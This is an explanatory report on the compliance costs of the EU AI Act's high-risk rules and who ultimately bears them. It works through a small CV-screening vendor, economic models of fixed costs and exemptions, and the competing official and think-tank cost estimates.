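# Who Bears the Compliance Costs of AI Regulation: Small Firms, Public Universities and Poorer Countries

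## What AI rules require and what compliance costs consist of

The compliance costs of AI regulation are what organisations spend to meet legal rules on artificial intelligence and to prove that they have met them. The best-known of these rules are in the European Union (EU) AI Act, in force since August 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans a few practices, imposes many duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and education, requires disclosure for some others and leaves the rest alone. The high-risk duties depend on the system rather than the size of the firm, so a firm of five people faces much the same list as a firm of fifty thousand. The organisation that must comply may not bear the whole cost. A software company, for example, may raise prices, hold down wages or drop the product. Economists call the way a cost is finally distributed after such adjustments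 its incidence.

### A ten-person company with a CV-screening tool

A ten-person company might sell a CV-screening tool to employers in the EU. The tool scores each application against the job description and gives recruiters a ranked list.

The company first has to classify the tool, which counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. Listed systems can be exempt from the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare a human assessment. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, according to *Article 6* in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the Act. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate such things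 as a person's work performance or reliability, and the tool does this when it scores applicants.

A tool that ranks job applicants would remain high-risk even if a recruiter signed off every ranking, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base the classification on intended purpose alone. Splitting the tool into a CV reader and a separate ranking module would not help, since the draft treats parts that jointly influence a decision as one system. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that a system producing a specific recommendation or evaluation cannot count as preparatory either. A company with a more modest product, such as one that only converts CVs to a common format, may well qualify for the exemption, but it still has to document its reasoning before the first sale, register the system in an EU database and hand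 over the assessment if an authority requests it.

Once the tool is high-risk, the company must meet every obligation listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 16*, some of which involve engineering work. Risk management is a continuous process in which the team identifies how the tool could harm applicants in normal use and foreseeable misuse, reduces those risks, tests the result and starts again when new information arrives. The obvious risk for a CV screener is that it marks down women, older people or applicants with foreign names. Data governance rules address the same risk by requiring the company to use relevant, representative and good-quality data for training, validation and testing, and to examine the data for bias. Checking for bias can require information on ethnicity or health, which companies may not ordinarily use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*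 (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, permits this use on six conditions, each of which adds to what the company must document. Among them are that no other data would serve and that the company deletes the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

The tool must also log its operation automatically, and the logs must be kept for at least six months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. It must be designed for human oversight, so that a person can understand its output, override it and stop the system. For a ranking tool, this probably means an interface that shows recruiters the reasons for a score and lets them override it.

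Most of the remaining duties involve proving compliance. A technical file describes the tool's design, data, tests and risk controls in enough detail for an authority to judge whether it complies. A quality management system is the company's set of written procedures for controlling development, testing, data handling and incident reporting. Small firms are allowed to simplify parts of both.

The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law's requirements. A CV tool needs no outside assessor. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most listed systems do the assessment themselves, while some biometric systems have to go to a notified body, an outside assessor that a government has approved. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps for self-assessment. The company checks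 its quality management system, checks its technical file against the legal requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and registers the tool. Self-assessment saves the company an auditor's fee, but it still has to do all the preparation. The saving may not be permanent, because the Commission can later require outside assessment for these uses, taking into account how much capacity the notified bodies have.

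After the sale, the company must follow a monitoring plan, collect evidence of how the tool performs, report serious incidents, and correct or withdraw the tool if it does not comply. If it built the tool on another firm's language model, as many small companies do, it also needs a written agreement with that supplier on information and technical access, and a ten-person company has little leverage in negotiating one.

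The tasks recur at very different rates:

| Task | Unit of the first effort | What makes the work recur |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | Organisation | Regular upkeep; a new type of product |
| Classification | System | A new intended purpose |
| Risk management | System | Retraining; new findings from use |
| Data governance | System | Each new data set |
| Technical file | System | Each change to the design |
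| Logging | System | Storage, which grows with use |
| Human oversight | System | Instructions and support for each customer |
| Conformity assessment and declaration | System | Each substantial modification |
| Registration | System | Changes to the registered details |
| Supplier agreement | Supplier | A change of supplier or model |
| Monitoring after sale | System | Continuous; grows with customers |

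Few of these costs depend much on how many employers buy the tool. A technical file takes about as much writing for a product with five customers as for one with five thousand, so it is a fixed cost, meaning one that does not grow with sales or users. A second product would reuse the quality management system but need its own file and assessment.

Substantial modification may be the most important entry for software, because software changes so often. Article 43 makes an exception for systems that keep learning after sale. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not trigger a new one. This helps a company that can predict its retraining schedule, but probably not a start-up that rebuilds its product twice a year.

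The company's accounts would record most of this as staff time, with smaller entries for lawyers, consultants, software and storage. They would not show delay or the founders' attention. Some of the spending would happen without the law, since a careful vendor would test its rankings for bias and keep logs to find faults anyway. The cost of the regulation is only what the company spends beyond that, which is hard to separate out when the same engineer runs the test and writes the report proving it was done.

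### Provider and deployer

Under the Act, the company is the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An employer that uses the tool is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its professional work.

Deployers have fewer obligations. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, ensure that their input data are relevant, monitor the system's performance and keep the logs they control. An employer must inform its workers before using a high-risk system on them, and must tell applicants when such a system plays a part in decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, so a public university that buys the tool for its own hiring must do an assessment that a private firm of the same size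 does not. None of this requires the deployer to examine the model's internal workings. Deployers will still send their vendors questions, and answering them is one of the few vendor costs that rise with each customer.

A deployer can become a provider without meaning to if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. The amended Article 25, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), then obliges the original provider to supply technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk. A university department that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to sort admission applications could therefore take on all of a provider's duties and have no right to help from the vendor.

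### The amended timetable

Under the original Act, the ten-person company would have had to comply by 2 August 2026. The European Union has since moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the recitals, which give the reasons for a law, the deadlines were moved because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time, and the burden had turned out "heavier than expected".

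A system that conforms to the standards counts as compliant with the matching legal requirement. Without them, a small firm has to decide for itself, or pay a lawyer to decide, what "representative" data are. European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

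No company has yet borne the full cost of these duties and nobody has measured it, so the euro figures in circulation are forecasts. Some firms have chosen to start preparing early and are already spending money on it, but the technical details of the requirements are unfinished.

A system already on the EU market by December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. The date that counts is when the first unit of that type and model was sold. If the ten-person company launches in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, it can keep selling to private employers without a technical file. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The first observed costs will therefore come from new and redesigned products, which may not be typical, and some vendors may delay a redesign to keep the exemption.

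### The GDPR as a stand-in

Researchers use an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), to measure compliance costs because no AI law yet offers comparable evidence. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and governs how organisations handle information about identifiable people. An organisation needs a legal ground for each use of personal data, must tell people what it does with their data, and must answer requests to see or delete them. It must also keep records of its processing, write an impact assessment before risky projects, and notify the regulator within 72 hours of a breach that endangers people. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the law took effect on a single day across the EU, economists can compare firms there with similar firms elsewhere that were much less exposed to it, using eight years of company accounts,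 website records and investment data.

The GDPR is an imperfect guide to the costs of the AI Act, whose high-risk rules work like a product-safety law. The GDPR covers almost every organisation that keeps a customer list or a payroll, and the work continues as long as the organisation holds the data. The AI Act's heavy duties apply to far fewer organisations, product by product, and the provider has to complete most of them before it earns anything from selling the product.

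The GDPR also restricts the use of personal data, which some firms depend on for revenue. A website that may no longer track its visitors loses advertising income, which reduces its profits on top of any legal fees. The AI Act's high-risk duties mostly allow a lawful product to stay on sale but require evidence about it. A fall in profits after the GDPR took effect in 2018 may therefore overstate the cost of paperwork alone, and it is little help in estimating the cost of assessing a product before launch. The ten-person company has to comply with both laws because it handles applicants' personal data.

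### Costs outside the EU, and which countries count as poor

EU rules also impose costs outside the EU. They spread abroad because firms want access to the EU market or because other governments copy the law, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect in 2012. A software exporter in Nairobi that wants European customers has to meet the AI Act, which covers foreign providers that sell into the EU, but it can weigh the expense against European revenue. When a government copies the law, local firms that never export also have to pay for compliance, and the government has to pay to staff a regulator.

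Small companies can be identified using the EU definition of an SME, which requires fewer than 250 staff and either turnover or a balance sheet total below set limits. Headcount is a poor measure for public universities, because one with three thousand employees may have a single lawyer and nobody who has ever written a technical file. For public institutions, a better measure of size is the staff and money they can spare for compliance.

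Researchers and policymakers usually group countries by the World Bank's classification of national income per person, which the Bank revises every July. The July 2025 revision set the upper limit at $1,135 a year for low-income countries, $4,495 for lower-middle-income countries and $13,935 for upper-middle-income countries. Strictly speaking, a low-income region is a group of low-income countries, such as Malawi, Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

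Much of the evidence about "poorer countries" comes from countries that are not among the poorest. Kenya, Nigeria and India recur in the literature, and all three were lower-middle-income in that edition. They have data protection laws, sizeable software industries and large cities where a company can hire a specialist lawyer. A compliance cost that is heavy but bearable for a firm in Bangalore could keep a firm in Lilongwe, Malawi, out of the European market. Surveys of exporters would then miss the Malawian firm because it does not export.

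## Why a fixed cost weighs more on small and poor organisations: the theory

Most of the compliance work for a product like the CV-screening tool is a fixed cost, so the share of revenue that a vendor spends on compliance depends on how widely the tool sells:

s = (F + vQ)/R

Here s is the cost share, F is the fixed cost of compliance, v is the compliance cost that each extra customer brings (answering an employer's questions about the tool, for example), Q is the number of customers and R is revenue. If every customer pays the same price p, revenue equals pQ and the formula becomes s = F/(pQ) + v/p. v/p is the same for a vendor of any size, while F/(pQ) halves when the number of customers doubles.

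In an invented example, F is €60,000 a year, v is €20 and the price is €2,000 a year. A vendor with 50 customers would spend 61% of its revenue on compliance, one with 300 would spend 11%, and one with 5,000 would spend 1.6%.

Size in this formula means sales per system, not headcount. A large company with twenty niche products has to write twenty technical files, while a tiny company with one very popular product can spread the cost of its single file over many sales.

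Most compliance work comes before the first sale, so its cost also depends on a firm's access to credit. If a vendor spends €60,000 once on a product that will sell for five years, the cost is €12,000 a year without interest, about €16,000 if it borrows at 10% and about €20,000 if it borrows at 20%. Firms that cannot borrow need the whole sum in advance.

### The smallest firm that can enter

A vendor's profit is (p − c)Q − F, where c is the cost of serving one customer, including v. Profit is zero at

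Q* = F/(p − c)

and a vendor that expects fewer customers than Q* does better to stay out. If c is €1,400, each customer contributes €600, and the vendor needs 100 customers just to recover its €60,000 of compliance.

Vendors also have other fixed costs, chiefly product development, which belong in the numerator. Suppose development costs €120,000 a year. Before the rule, with a unit cost of €1,380, a vendor broke even at 194 customers. With the rule in force and the price unchanged, it needs 300, so a newcomer that expected between 194 and 299 customers no longer enters the market. A vendor that has already spent its development money can ignore that expense when deciding whether to stay, and needs only 100 customers to cover compliance. New fixed costs are therefore harder on newcomers than on firms already in the market.

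A fixed cost affects prices less directly. It does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so a vendor that stays in the market has no immediate reason to charge more. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) contains a similar result in its model of competition in the large general-purpose AI systems that other products build on. Fixed spending common to the competing alternatives does not affect the comparison between them unless it is large enough to change who takes part.

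Once some vendors leave, the rest face less competition and can raise their prices. A textbook model gives a rough idea of how much. It assumes identical vendors that compete by choosing how much to sell, a straight-line demand curve, and free entry until profit falls to zero. Each vendor's margin p − c then equals bq, where q is its sales and b is the fall in price for each extra unit sold in the market. Profit before fixed costs is bq², and free entry reduces this to F, which here includes all of a vendor's fixed costs, so the margin is √(bF).

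Raising fixed costs from €120,000 to €180,000 multiplies the margin by √1.5, or about 1.22. In the example, the margin rises from €620 to €759 and the price from €2,000 to about €2,160. The higher price brings the break-even point back down from 300 customers to about 237. Customers pay €159 more a year, of which only €20 covers the extra cost of serving them. If the market also had a vendor with 5,000 customers, and it kept them all at the new price, it would take in nearly €800,000 more and spend €160,000 on compliance, so the rule would leave it better off.

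None of this happens if something else holds the price down. For example, employers who can easily go back to reading CVs by hand will not pay €2,160, so the break-even point stays at 300.

These knock-on effects can be larger than the compliance bill itself. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied how the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act affected cement makers. He argued that where fixed costs shape an industry, the usual analysis, based on an engineer's estimate of compliance costs, misses the effects on entry, investment and market power. Using a model that included these effects, he found that the amendments had mainly made it more expensive to enter the industry, with losses of between $810 million and $3.2 billion. Cement is very different from software, but any forecast that multiplies hours by wages leaves out the same effects.

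### Who ends up paying

The AI Act places its high-risk duties mainly on the provider, which determines who must do the work but not who bears the cost. At first the owners pay, because prices stay the same and the fixed cost comes out of profit. As vendors leave the market and prices rise, customers pay part of the cost. Employees may pay some of it through smaller raises, though engineers who can easily find another job probably pay little. Founders cannot shift the cost as easily, and many will absorb it by working unpaid evenings.

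A fixed compliance cost also harms people who would have bought a product that is now never built. Suppose 200 employers would buy a CV screener for a language with few speakers. Before the rule, a vendor needed 194 customers to break even, so somebody would have built it. The cost of complying raises that number above 200, so nobody does. The employers' loss doesn't appear in any company's accounts, because no company spent anything.

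Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker (2011) model such a case in *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure*. A general website covers all of a consumer's interests fairly well, and a specialist site covers a few of them better. The specialist enters only if its revenue exceeds a fixed entry cost. Both sites earn more if they can use customer data, but a privacy rule requires each to get the consumer's consent first. Consenting takes the same effort on either site, but the general site offers more in return, so the consumer may consent only there.

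Suppose a site covering all of a consumer's interests would earn 10 with data and 6 without. A specialist covering a fifth of those interests would then earn 2 with data and 1.2 without. If entry costs 1.5, the specialist enters only if there is no consent rule. With the rule, consumers gain some privacy but lose the better niche product. The effect is strongest for free services, because they have no price to cut in compensation.

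This result depends on consent being a one-time effort that does not grow with the amount of data a firm uses. Campbell and colleagues point out that one might otherwise expect privacy rules to help small firms, because large firms gain most from large stores of data.

A public university that builds its own admissions tool has no price to raise and no owners to absorb the cost of compliance. In the formula, R becomes the budget it can spend on the tool. Compliance leaves less of that budget for other uses, so students or staff are likely to bear the cost through services that the university cuts or never starts.

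### The same duties in a poorer country

Lower wages make part of compliance cheaper in a poorer country. Other parts have a world price. A firm buys the text of technical standards, advice from a European lawyer or an outside assessor's time at roughly the same price wherever it is based. The fixed cost can therefore be split in two:

F = wH + M

where w is the local hourly wage, H is the hours of work and M is the cost of imported services.

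Suppose a firm in a rich country needs 1,000 hours of labour at €40 an hour and €20,000 of imported services to comply. Its fixed cost is €60,000, or 10% of its €600,000 revenue. A similar firm in a poorer country pays €6 an hour for labour but the same price for imported services, so its fixed cost is €26,000. If its revenue is lower in the same proportion as its wages, it earns €90,000 and spends 29% of that on compliance.

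Local labour accounts for none of the difference. It takes 6.7% of revenue in both countries, while imported services take 3.3% in the rich country and 22% in the poorer one. The result is sensitive to several assumptions, which the table varies one at a time:

| Case | Local labour | Imported services | Revenue | Cost share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm in a rich country | €40,000 | €20,000 | €600,000 | 10% |
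| Firm in a poorer country, selling at home | €6,000 | €20,000 | €90,000 | 29% |
| Local experts replace the imported services (500 more hours at €6) | €9,000 | none | €90,000 | 10% |
| Local specialists cost €20 an hour | €20,000 | €20,000 | €90,000 | 44% |
| The firm exports and earns as much as the rich-country firm | €6,000 | €20,000 | €600,000 | 4% |

A firm in a poorer country that already sells at European prices and in European quantities has an advantage, because it pays less for the same paperwork. The burden is heavy for a firm that earns local prices and has to comply, either because its government has copied the European law or because it is trying to start exporting from a small home market.

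The case with specialists at €20 an hour is plausible because people who can write a technical file in English can often work remotely for foreign clients, and a local firm has to match what those clients pay. The table also leaves out exchange-rate risk. If the local currency loses a fifth of its value, the firm's wages and revenue fall by a fifth in euros while the imported services still cost €20,000, and the 29% rises to 34%.

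The entry threshold is also higher in the poorer country. If prices and unit costs are also 15% of the rich-country level, each customer contributes €90 instead of €600. The firm then needs 289 customers to recover its compliance costs, compared with 100 in the rich country. It may need even more, because unit costs include cloud computing, whose price does not fall with local wages.

### When exempting small firms is efficient

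If fixed costs weigh most on small firms, the obvious remedy is to give them lighter duties, which economists call tiering. Brock and Evans (1985) set out an early formal case for it in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*. In their model, the regulator taxes a harmful activity, and collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money. Firms differ in size because some have better managers. When larger firms can comply at lower cost relative to their size, tiered rules may, under certain circumstances, be Pareto-superior to uniform ones, leaving somebody better off and nobody worse off.

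A simple version of the argument compares the cost that an exemption saves with the harm that it lets through. Let D be the harm per customer that the rule prevents. Exempting a vendor saves F + vQ and allows DQ of extra harm, so it is worthwhile if

Q < F/(D − v)

provided D is larger than v. With F at €60,000, v at €20 and D at €200, the exemption should cover vendors with fewer than 333 customers. If D is €1,000, it should stop at 61.

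This condition does not depend on the number of employees. A CV screener that marks down women does the same harm to each applicant whether its vendor employs ten people or ten thousand. A ten-person vendor with a few very large employers as customers can rank hundreds of thousands of applicants. The EU's definition of an SME, which is based on staff numbers and finances, is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an exemption would allow.

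Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, showed that even this comparison is too simple because it takes each firm's output as given. In his model, the regulator cannot see how productive a firm is, whereas Brock and Evans assumed it could. Regulation adds a fixed cost and a cost per unit, and it reduces but does not eliminate the harm from each unit. Firms that produce up to a set limit are exempt. The most productive firms exceed the limit and comply. Firms in the middle hold their output at the limit to stay exempt, and the least productive would produce less than the limit anyway.

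Raising the exemption limit leads some firms that used to comply to cut their output and become exempt, which can raise or lower total harm. Suppose a firm serves 500 customers, and each customer suffers €50 of harm if it complies and €200 if it doesn't. When it complies, total harm is €25,000. If it shrinks to an exemption limit of 100 customers, total harm falls to €20,000, but if the limit is 200, total harm rises to €40,000. Firms already at the limit expand when it is raised, which adds both profit and harm. A generous exemption also keeps in business some firms that could not survive if they had to comply.

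This last group explains Kaplow's surprising result that exempting no firms can be the best policy, however high compliance costs are. If a vendor makes €620 on each customer but does €700 of harm to other people, each sale leaves society €80 worse off, so society gains if the rule drives that vendor out of the market.

Higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a higher exemption limit. A firm that is just willing to cut its output to become exempt saves compliance costs equal to the profit it gives up, so the only net effect of its decision is the change in harm.

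Small firms may even do more harm per user than large ones. Kaplow notes that they have less reputation to lose and that many are judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay damages. Exemptions also draw harmful activity towards exempt firms. He cites US evidence that air pollution rules shifted production to small new plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this shift contributed to worse air quality.

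In theory, the government could avoid the problem by taxing exempt and regulated output at separate rates, each equal to the harm that output causes. Firms could then choose whether to comply. But governments rarely use such taxes, and few regulators could put a price on the harm a biased ranking does to an applicant.

The regulator could also grant relief case by case. Using a model of environmental rules, Earnhart, Jacobson and colleagues found in *Discretionary Exemptions from Environmental Regulation* that this can improve welfare when the rule is otherwise inflexible, because it moves the clean-up to the firms that can do it most cheaply. The benefit depends on the regulator being fully informed and acting in the public interest. A new AI authority with few staff would struggle to be fully informed.

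The case for exempting small AI providers is therefore good when a tool reaches few people and can do each of them little harm, but weak when the tool decides who gets a job or a loan. Most uses on the AI Act's high-risk list are of this second kind.

### Compliance staff in US firms

The formula implies that the cost share falls steadily as firms grow. The most detailed test of this is *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023), which estimates the share of each firm's wage bill spent on complying with regulation of all kinds.

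They started from a government database that describes 19,636 work tasks by occupation. Using keywords and then checking by hand, they identified 829 tasks that involve regulation and gave each a weight between 0 and 1. From these weights they estimated the share of time that each occupation spends on regulation. Compliance officers spend 34% of their time on it, because they also have other tasks. They applied these shares to survey data on occupations and wages in about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on regulatory tasks, or 3.33% on a broader definition that includes tax.

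The share of the wage bill that firms spend on compliance rises from about 1.1% for firms with one or two employees to about 1.67% at around 500 employees, then declines. Near the peak, the share is 47% higher than for the smallest firms and 18% higher than for the largest. The formula predicts that the share falls with size, so it fits the pattern only above 500 employees.

Fixed costs do seem to explain the decline at the top. Larger firms leave more of their compliance work to specialists, whose share of it almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000. A specialist's salary is a fixed cost that only a large enough firm can justify.

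The rise below 500 may occur because the law requires less of small firms, or because small firms comply less when inspectors seldom visit. Trebbi and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations using data from twelve federal agencies. They measured changes in requirements by the agencies' own estimates of compliance hours and changes in enforcement by the number of regulatory staff, then sorted tasks by which of the two they responded to. Tasks that respond to requirements account for 97% of the gap between the smallest firms and those near the peak, while spending on tasks that respond to enforcement hardly varies with firm size.

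So existing exemptions explain the pattern better than weak enforcement does, though the two effects are hard to separate. About a third of the tasks responded to both or could not be assigned to either, and the researchers split these evenly between the two. Agency staff numbers are also a rough measure of how often agencies inspect a five-person firm.

If lighter rules explain the US figures, those figures do not contradict the formula, which applies to firms that face the same fixed cost F. US legislators had already reduced F for small firms in many areas of law. The AI Act lets small providers simplify some documents but still imposes most of the high-risk duties on them, so its costs should follow the formula more closely than those of US regulation as a whole.

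The index probably also understates what small firms spend. It excludes outside lawyers and consultants. In industry surveys, these advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but those figures cover whole sectors, and a firm with no lawyer of its own is likely to buy more outside advice. The index also omits the hours that self-employed people and owners of unincorporated firms spend on paperwork, because the underlying US Bureau of Labor Statistics survey does not cover them. Trebbi and colleagues cite an older study by Hopkins (1995) that measured paperwork and tax compliance costs against turnover instead of wages and found that they were about twice as high for the smallest firms as for the largest.

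For a law like the AI Act, the more serious omission is that the index does not separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system. It also covers only existing firms, so it misses start-ups that abandoned their product because of F and have no payroll to survey.

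## Estimates made before the EU AI Act applied: cost models and company surveys

Most of the cost forecasts for the AI Act's high-risk duties in press articles, lobbying papers and consultants' blogs go back to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo et al., 2021). CEPS, a Brussels think tank, wrote the study for the European Commission with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. They finished it in April 2021, the month the Commission proposed the Act. Because they had no final legal text to work from, they priced five requirements from the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI: training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy.

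### The standard cost model

The team used the Standard Cost Model, a Dutch method for measuring red tape that almost every EU country has since adopted. In outline:

cost = (hours × hourly wage + purchases) × times per year − what the firm would spend anyway

An analyst splits each legal duty into small activities, such as reading the rule, checking data or holding a meeting. German government tables give a standard time for each activity, depending on its complexity. For the training-data requirement, the estimate was 28 hours for testing, five hours for ensuring data quality, and six and a half hours for specifying how the system learns and correcting its biases. The last figure seems low for a system that screens CVs.

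All five requirements together take 343 hours per system:

| Requirement | Hours | Labour at €32 an hour | Purchases and extra staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | none | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
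| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The purchases and extra staff consist of a fifth of a full-time post (€12,800), security testing (€5,000) and additional data (€500).

The hourly wage of €32 is the EU average for the information and communication sector. Industry experts told the team it was too low for AI specialists, but the team kept it because those experts worked in richer economies. At €64 an hour, the total would rise to about €53,000.

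Legal advice would add more. Renda and colleagues found hourly fees of €250 to €1,600 but left them out because the need for advice varies so much between firms. Forty hours of advice would cost between €10,000 and €64,000, so this omitted cost could be larger than everything in the table. Small firms seldom have a lawyer on staff, and everyone the team consulted agreed that legal fees would burden these firms most.

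It is also unclear how often a firm would pay the €29,277. The study calls it an annual cost, but it includes one-off tasks such as reading the rules, and the projections for the whole economy multiply it by the value of each year's AI investment. For a product that sells for five years, the firm would pay €29,277 in total if the cost is one-off and about €146,000 if it is annual.

The study's best-known figure, 17%, is €29,277 divided by €170,000, the assumed cost of developing one AI system. The team took the €170,000 from price guides on commercial websites, which put a customised system at $100,000 to $300,000. It then assumed that compliance costs rise in proportion to development costs, so a €340,000 system costs twice as much to bring into compliance. This makes it easy to add up costs across an economy, but it assumes that compliance has no fixed cost, so the model cannot show whether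 small products bear a heavier burden. By the same rule, a €5,000 system would need only €861 of compliance work, which would hardly pay for a technical file.

The last step deducts the cost of what firms would do without the law, which the study calls "business as usual". The team estimated this without observing what AI companies were already doing. It assumed that the best-prepared sector, information technology, would avoid half the cost, and ranked the other sectors by how intensively they used data. Transport firms began with a saving of less than 6%. The team then assumed that other sectors would catch up, which raised the average saving to 36% by 2025 and reduced the cost per system to €18,629, or 11% of development cost.

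### How €29,277 became €6,000

In its official impact assessment, the European Commission used the same study but estimated €6,000–7,000 per system, less than a quarter of the original figure. It assigned the €7,764 for human oversight to the organisations that use the system. It left out the €10,733 for robustness and accuracy because companies would normally test for these anyway. It then cut the remaining €10,000 or so by a third to account for other work that firms would do without the law.

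Each cut is defensible, but together they probably go too far. The provider still has to build the screen on which a recruiter can overrule a ranking, even if the employer pays for the recruiter's time. The deduction of about a third was an average over all five requirements. Once the Commission had removed robustness testing, the requirement a software firm is most likely to meet already, it could expect less overlap between the remaining requirements and what firms already do. However, the Commission argued that firms with sensitive products would take above-average care anyway, which would reduce the extra cost further.

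The Commission compared this cost with the average value that a firm adds in a year (its sales minus what it buys in). An average SME adds €174,000, a firm with fewer than ten employees €69,000 and a large firm €71.6 million. The cost therefore equals about 10% of the smallest firms' value added and 0.01% of a large firm's. The Commission still concluded that the requirements would not keep SMEs out of the market. It was relying partly on support measures, whose monetary value it could not determine, and partly on technical standards, most of which were unfinished in October 2026.

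### Assessment and the quality management system

Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of the conformity assessment separately, at €23,000 for a notified body to examine a single product. Of this, €4,800 pays for 150 hours of preparing the technical file in-house, and the other €18,200 goes to the notified body for review, testing and audit. The estimate of 150 hours comes from an earlier study of laptops. If the AI system is part of a product that already needs an assessment, the extra cost falls to €16,800.

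The CV-screening company would not pay the €18,200, because it assesses its own product. The study took as its model the EU's medical-device rules, under which an outside body assesses the product. People who quote €23,000 for every high-risk system overlook this difference.

The largest official cost figure is €193,000–330,000 for a firm that has to set up a quality management system. It comes mainly from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a medical-device firm with 100 employees launching one product. At a later workshop, six of eleven respondents thought his numbers were the most realistic estimates.

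The quality management system accounts for only €80,000–160,000 of that sum. The rest covers training, an information security system, paperwork for one product, and fees for outside audits and reviews. A firm that assesses itself would save those fees, reducing the range to about €125,000–225,000. Without the security system, which the study predicted would become good practice, the range would be €95,000–195,000.

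Keeping the system up to date costs another €71,400 a year, made up of €9,000 for an outside audit and €62,400 for one full-time employee. For a firm that already has a quality system, the study estimates a first-year set-up cost of €117,750–174,800 and the same €71,400 a year. That annual figure is probably too high, because the study also describes the employee's work as normal practice in such firms.

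### Where €31 billion and €400,000 came from

Mueller estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (July 2021) that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He worked at the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

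The €31 billion figure can be reproduced from the 2021 study's highest projection, which covers every AI system in the EU, high-risk or not, and does not subtract what companies would spend without regulation. Projected annual costs rise from €2.7 billion in 2021 to €11.4 billion in 2025 and total €31.3 billion over the five years. If only 10% of systems are high-risk and that spending is subtracted, the total is €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with outside conformity assessments.

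Three members of the study team, Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, objected on both counts in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). They also disputed Mueller's claim that sectors making up about 35% of the economy counted as high-risk, because the Act covers only particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not timetabling tools. Even if the 35% figure were right, applying it would reduce the €31 billion to about €11 billion.

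Mueller had better grounds for calling the Commission's figure for the share of high-risk applications arbitrary. The Commission reasoned that high-risk uses would be exceptional and so should make up no more than 5% to 15% of applications. Renda and colleagues assumed 10% and said the true share was unknown. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, also disputed the 10% when he asked for a new impact assessment. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller said that the debate depended on this share. He was largely right about the total cost, but the share does not affect the cost to one firm with one high-risk product.

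The share will also change as firms respond to the law. Some of the study's interviewees said they might avoid regulated products altogether. The study correctly notes that this would lower the total compliance cost, but it therefore counts a decision not to build a product, such as a CV screener, as a saving.

The two sides also disagreed about business as usual. The Commission told Tech Monitor that companies already have to make their systems robust and accurate to sell them. Mueller answered that, if so, the law was hardly necessary, and the Commission replied that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' good will. The disagreement shows a limit of deducting business-as-usual costs, which is that the more firms already do what the law requires, the less it changes as well as costs.

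The €400,000 is the study's upper figure of €330,050 plus the first year's €71,400. Mueller's press release presented it as the maximum for a typical SME that "deploys" a high-risk system, but the Act requires providers, not deployers, to have a quality system. The figure is also for a firm of 100 people that starts with no quality system and incurs the highest cost in every category. For a firm of 50, the study's first-year range is €216,000–319,000.

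The Commission called the €400,000 case "truly exceptional" because most of the companies concerned already had quality systems. According to ITIF, Commission staff gave the same reason for leaving the cost out of the impact assessment and said that including it would be "misleading". Makers of machinery or medical devices plausibly do have such systems already. A start-up with a CV-screening tool is much less likely to have one, but needs it even though it assesses its own product. The Commission's figure of €6,000–7,000 does not include the cost of a quality system.

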